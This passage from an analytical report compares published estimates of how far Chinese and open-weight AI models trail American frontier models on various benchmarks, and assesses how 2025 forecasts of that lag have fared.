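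The group suggests that developers of open models either fail to remove test questions from their training data or tune their models to do well on familiar tests. It suspects that the gap on real work is larger still, because big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, though it calls this last point speculation.

The private figure may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. OpenAI has had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, and the ARC puzzles pass through developers' servers during testing, so closed models may have had help on two of the "private" sources. The group had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which measurements to accept and overruled it in several cases, always to include more measurements.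 Only six of the 17 benchmarks had scores from one independent tester using the same set-up throughout.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a shorter gap of about 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It fitted a trend to data from METR, a research organisation that measures the longest task a model can usually complete. METR's tasks are private, so this estimate doesn't fit the pattern. However, a commenter on the WeirdML group's post noted that METR's latest result for a Chinese model was from November 2025, when Kimi K2 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost nine months older. Unless METR had tested several more Chinese models by September, Mozilla's trend is based on very little data about them.

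### Gaps in points

The most dramatic reports of China catching up measured the gap in benchmark scores. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of Bloomberg, tracks scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap was 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that it fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

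That last figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4. The difference looks larger when counting mistakes instead of correct answers, because DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, 14% more than the 16.6 Anthropic's lost. As scores approach 100, the gaps between them shrink whether or not the models are becoming more alike. According to Bloomberg Intelligence's own report, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

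A harder test gave a very different result within weeks. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported an 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis's index in November, which was 28% of the leader's score.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), draws an equally strong conclusion from votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. It says that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". According to The Next Web (2026), the scores behind this in March were 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a ByteDance model, a difference of 2.7%.

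The percentage means very little, because Arena's ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. Under the standard rating formula, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Arena measures which answer a person likes better, often on everyday requests that several models handle well. Its results can show that customers would barely notice a difference, but not that the models are equally good at hard work.

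The same Stanford report found the gap between open and closed models had widened again, from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. The March gap is larger than the gap between the two countries, which implies the best Chinese model on Arena that month was closed.

### The estimates in months side by side

| Estimate | Followers | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Open models | Capabilities index | 3 months |
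| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open models | Capabilities index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models | METR's tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open models | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Open models | Its own hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
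| Epoch AI, in Ahmed, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Not specified | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, in Mint, January 2026 | Chinese models | Not specified | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests, two of them non-public | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open models | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

The estimates of six months or more mostly come from strict matching rules, unfamiliar tests or comparisons of Chinese models with American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests. The best Chinese models in 2026 were probably usually about four months behind on well-known tests and six to eight months behind on unfamiliar work.

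Several of the groups producing these numbers have a stake in them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and its parent department administers the chip controls. On the other side, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. CAISI did take precautions, choosing its tests before seeing the results, running V4 on its own rented chips, and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. The WeirdML group, which has no connection with the US government, found a similar lag on private tests, so CAISI's figure can be explained without bias.

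All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, so they may understate the lag when leaders hold back their best models, as Epoch AI notes.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow the leaders closely. The difference of about seven months is the combined benefit of distillation, methods that American companies have already proved, bought-in training data and access to American chips. This figure is one author's judgement, and it is smaller than the ten months that the earlier illustration gave for distillation alone.

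### Whether the gap has grown since R1

The WeirdML group found that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. According to Mint, Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models shows the same pattern. CAISI's trend lines also show the gap widening. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-model lag rose only from three months to four, and that change is weak evidence of any trend because it compares an average over almost three years with one over five months.

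AISI found the opposite for hacking. The Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap when The Decoder compared it with CAISI's chart in the spring. That summer, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 brought Chinese models unusually close on the same index. By late November, Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. This was a projection, and nobody had measured a nine-month lag on a broad index by then.

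These results are consistent with a lag that was unusually small in early 2025 and has since varied from release to release around a fairly stable level. Even R1's closeness depended on the test. On WeirdML, which asks models to solve unfamiliar machine-learning problems, R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but "did not actually catch up", according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. A forecaster who assumed a normal lag of 130 days from January 2025 onwards would have underestimated the followers' lag on most of the stricter measures.

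### How the 2025 forecasts fared

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. This was more a measurement of V3 than a forecast, but it has held up better than most forecasts. Fifteen months later, CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind, which is in the middle of his range. The WeirdML group's lower figure for private tests is also in the middle of that range.

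His claim that the crossover point, when reasoning was still cheap to train, would soon end is half right. As he predicted, the gap widened after R1 from its unusually small size in early 2025, but it then settled at several months. Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba all had strong reasoning models in 2026, so more followers could afford the technique, even though the leaders' spending had risen enormously.

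The AI Futures Project forecast that China would trail by three to six months through 2028, and *AI 2027* put the lag at about six months in mid-2026. Measurements that summer ranged from a few weeks on one index to about seven months on AISI's simulated attack, so both forecasts are reasonable so far. If CAISI's tests are the better guide, the forecast lag was slightly too short. The group had also assumed that China would begin pooling its computing power in 2026, but Chinese companies were still releasing rival models that autumn. By the group's argument, having chips scattered across companies should have made the lag longer. Either compute matters less than the group thought, or Chinese developers got more help than it allowed for from American models and from rented or smuggled chips.

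In May 2025 Recorded Future estimated, based largely on Arena-style ratings, that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and that the lag was shortening. The estimate matched public tests at the time but was too low for hacking, where AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released that year. The lag did not shorten in the following months on the WeirdML group's measure, but by mid-2026 it was shortening on AISI's and Bloomberg Intelligence's. Recorded Future also expected Chinese models to outperform American ones at times or in some sectors. Kimi K3 did so in July 2026, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Recorded Future's main forecast, that China won't sustainably overtake the United States by 2030, remains open.

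K3's win also decided the most public of these forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard within a year. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this prediction as correct because K3 reached first place on Arena's web-development board, but acknowledges that the model led only on that task.

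Before K3's result, State of AI Report had set a stricter standard in *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, which said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the result should cover broad ability and survive routine leaderboard updates. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index, and in Arena's broader text ranking Axios reported only that it had passed Claude Opus 4.8. By that standard, the prediction was wrong. Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese laboratory having taken the lead.

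The 2024 edition of the same series deserves more credit for predicting that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning tests. R1 did so within months, though its leads on the three tests cited were all under one point, so "matched" would be more accurate. Still, the prediction shows that a fast open replication was foreseeable before DeepSeek's release, and writers who expected one had little reason to change their view in January 2025. The publication grades its own forecasts, and counts 33 of 69 as correct since 2018.

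All these statements come from companies, analysts and commentators. None is a probability from an organisation that asks many forecasters the same question, such as Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative or the Forecasting Research Institute, so they can't show whether forecasters as a group changed their expectations about the American lead or open models when R1 came out. A question could show this only if it was open before 20 January 2025 and specified in advance the test, the rule for a match and the closing date. The dispute over K3's grade arose because the rule was too loose.
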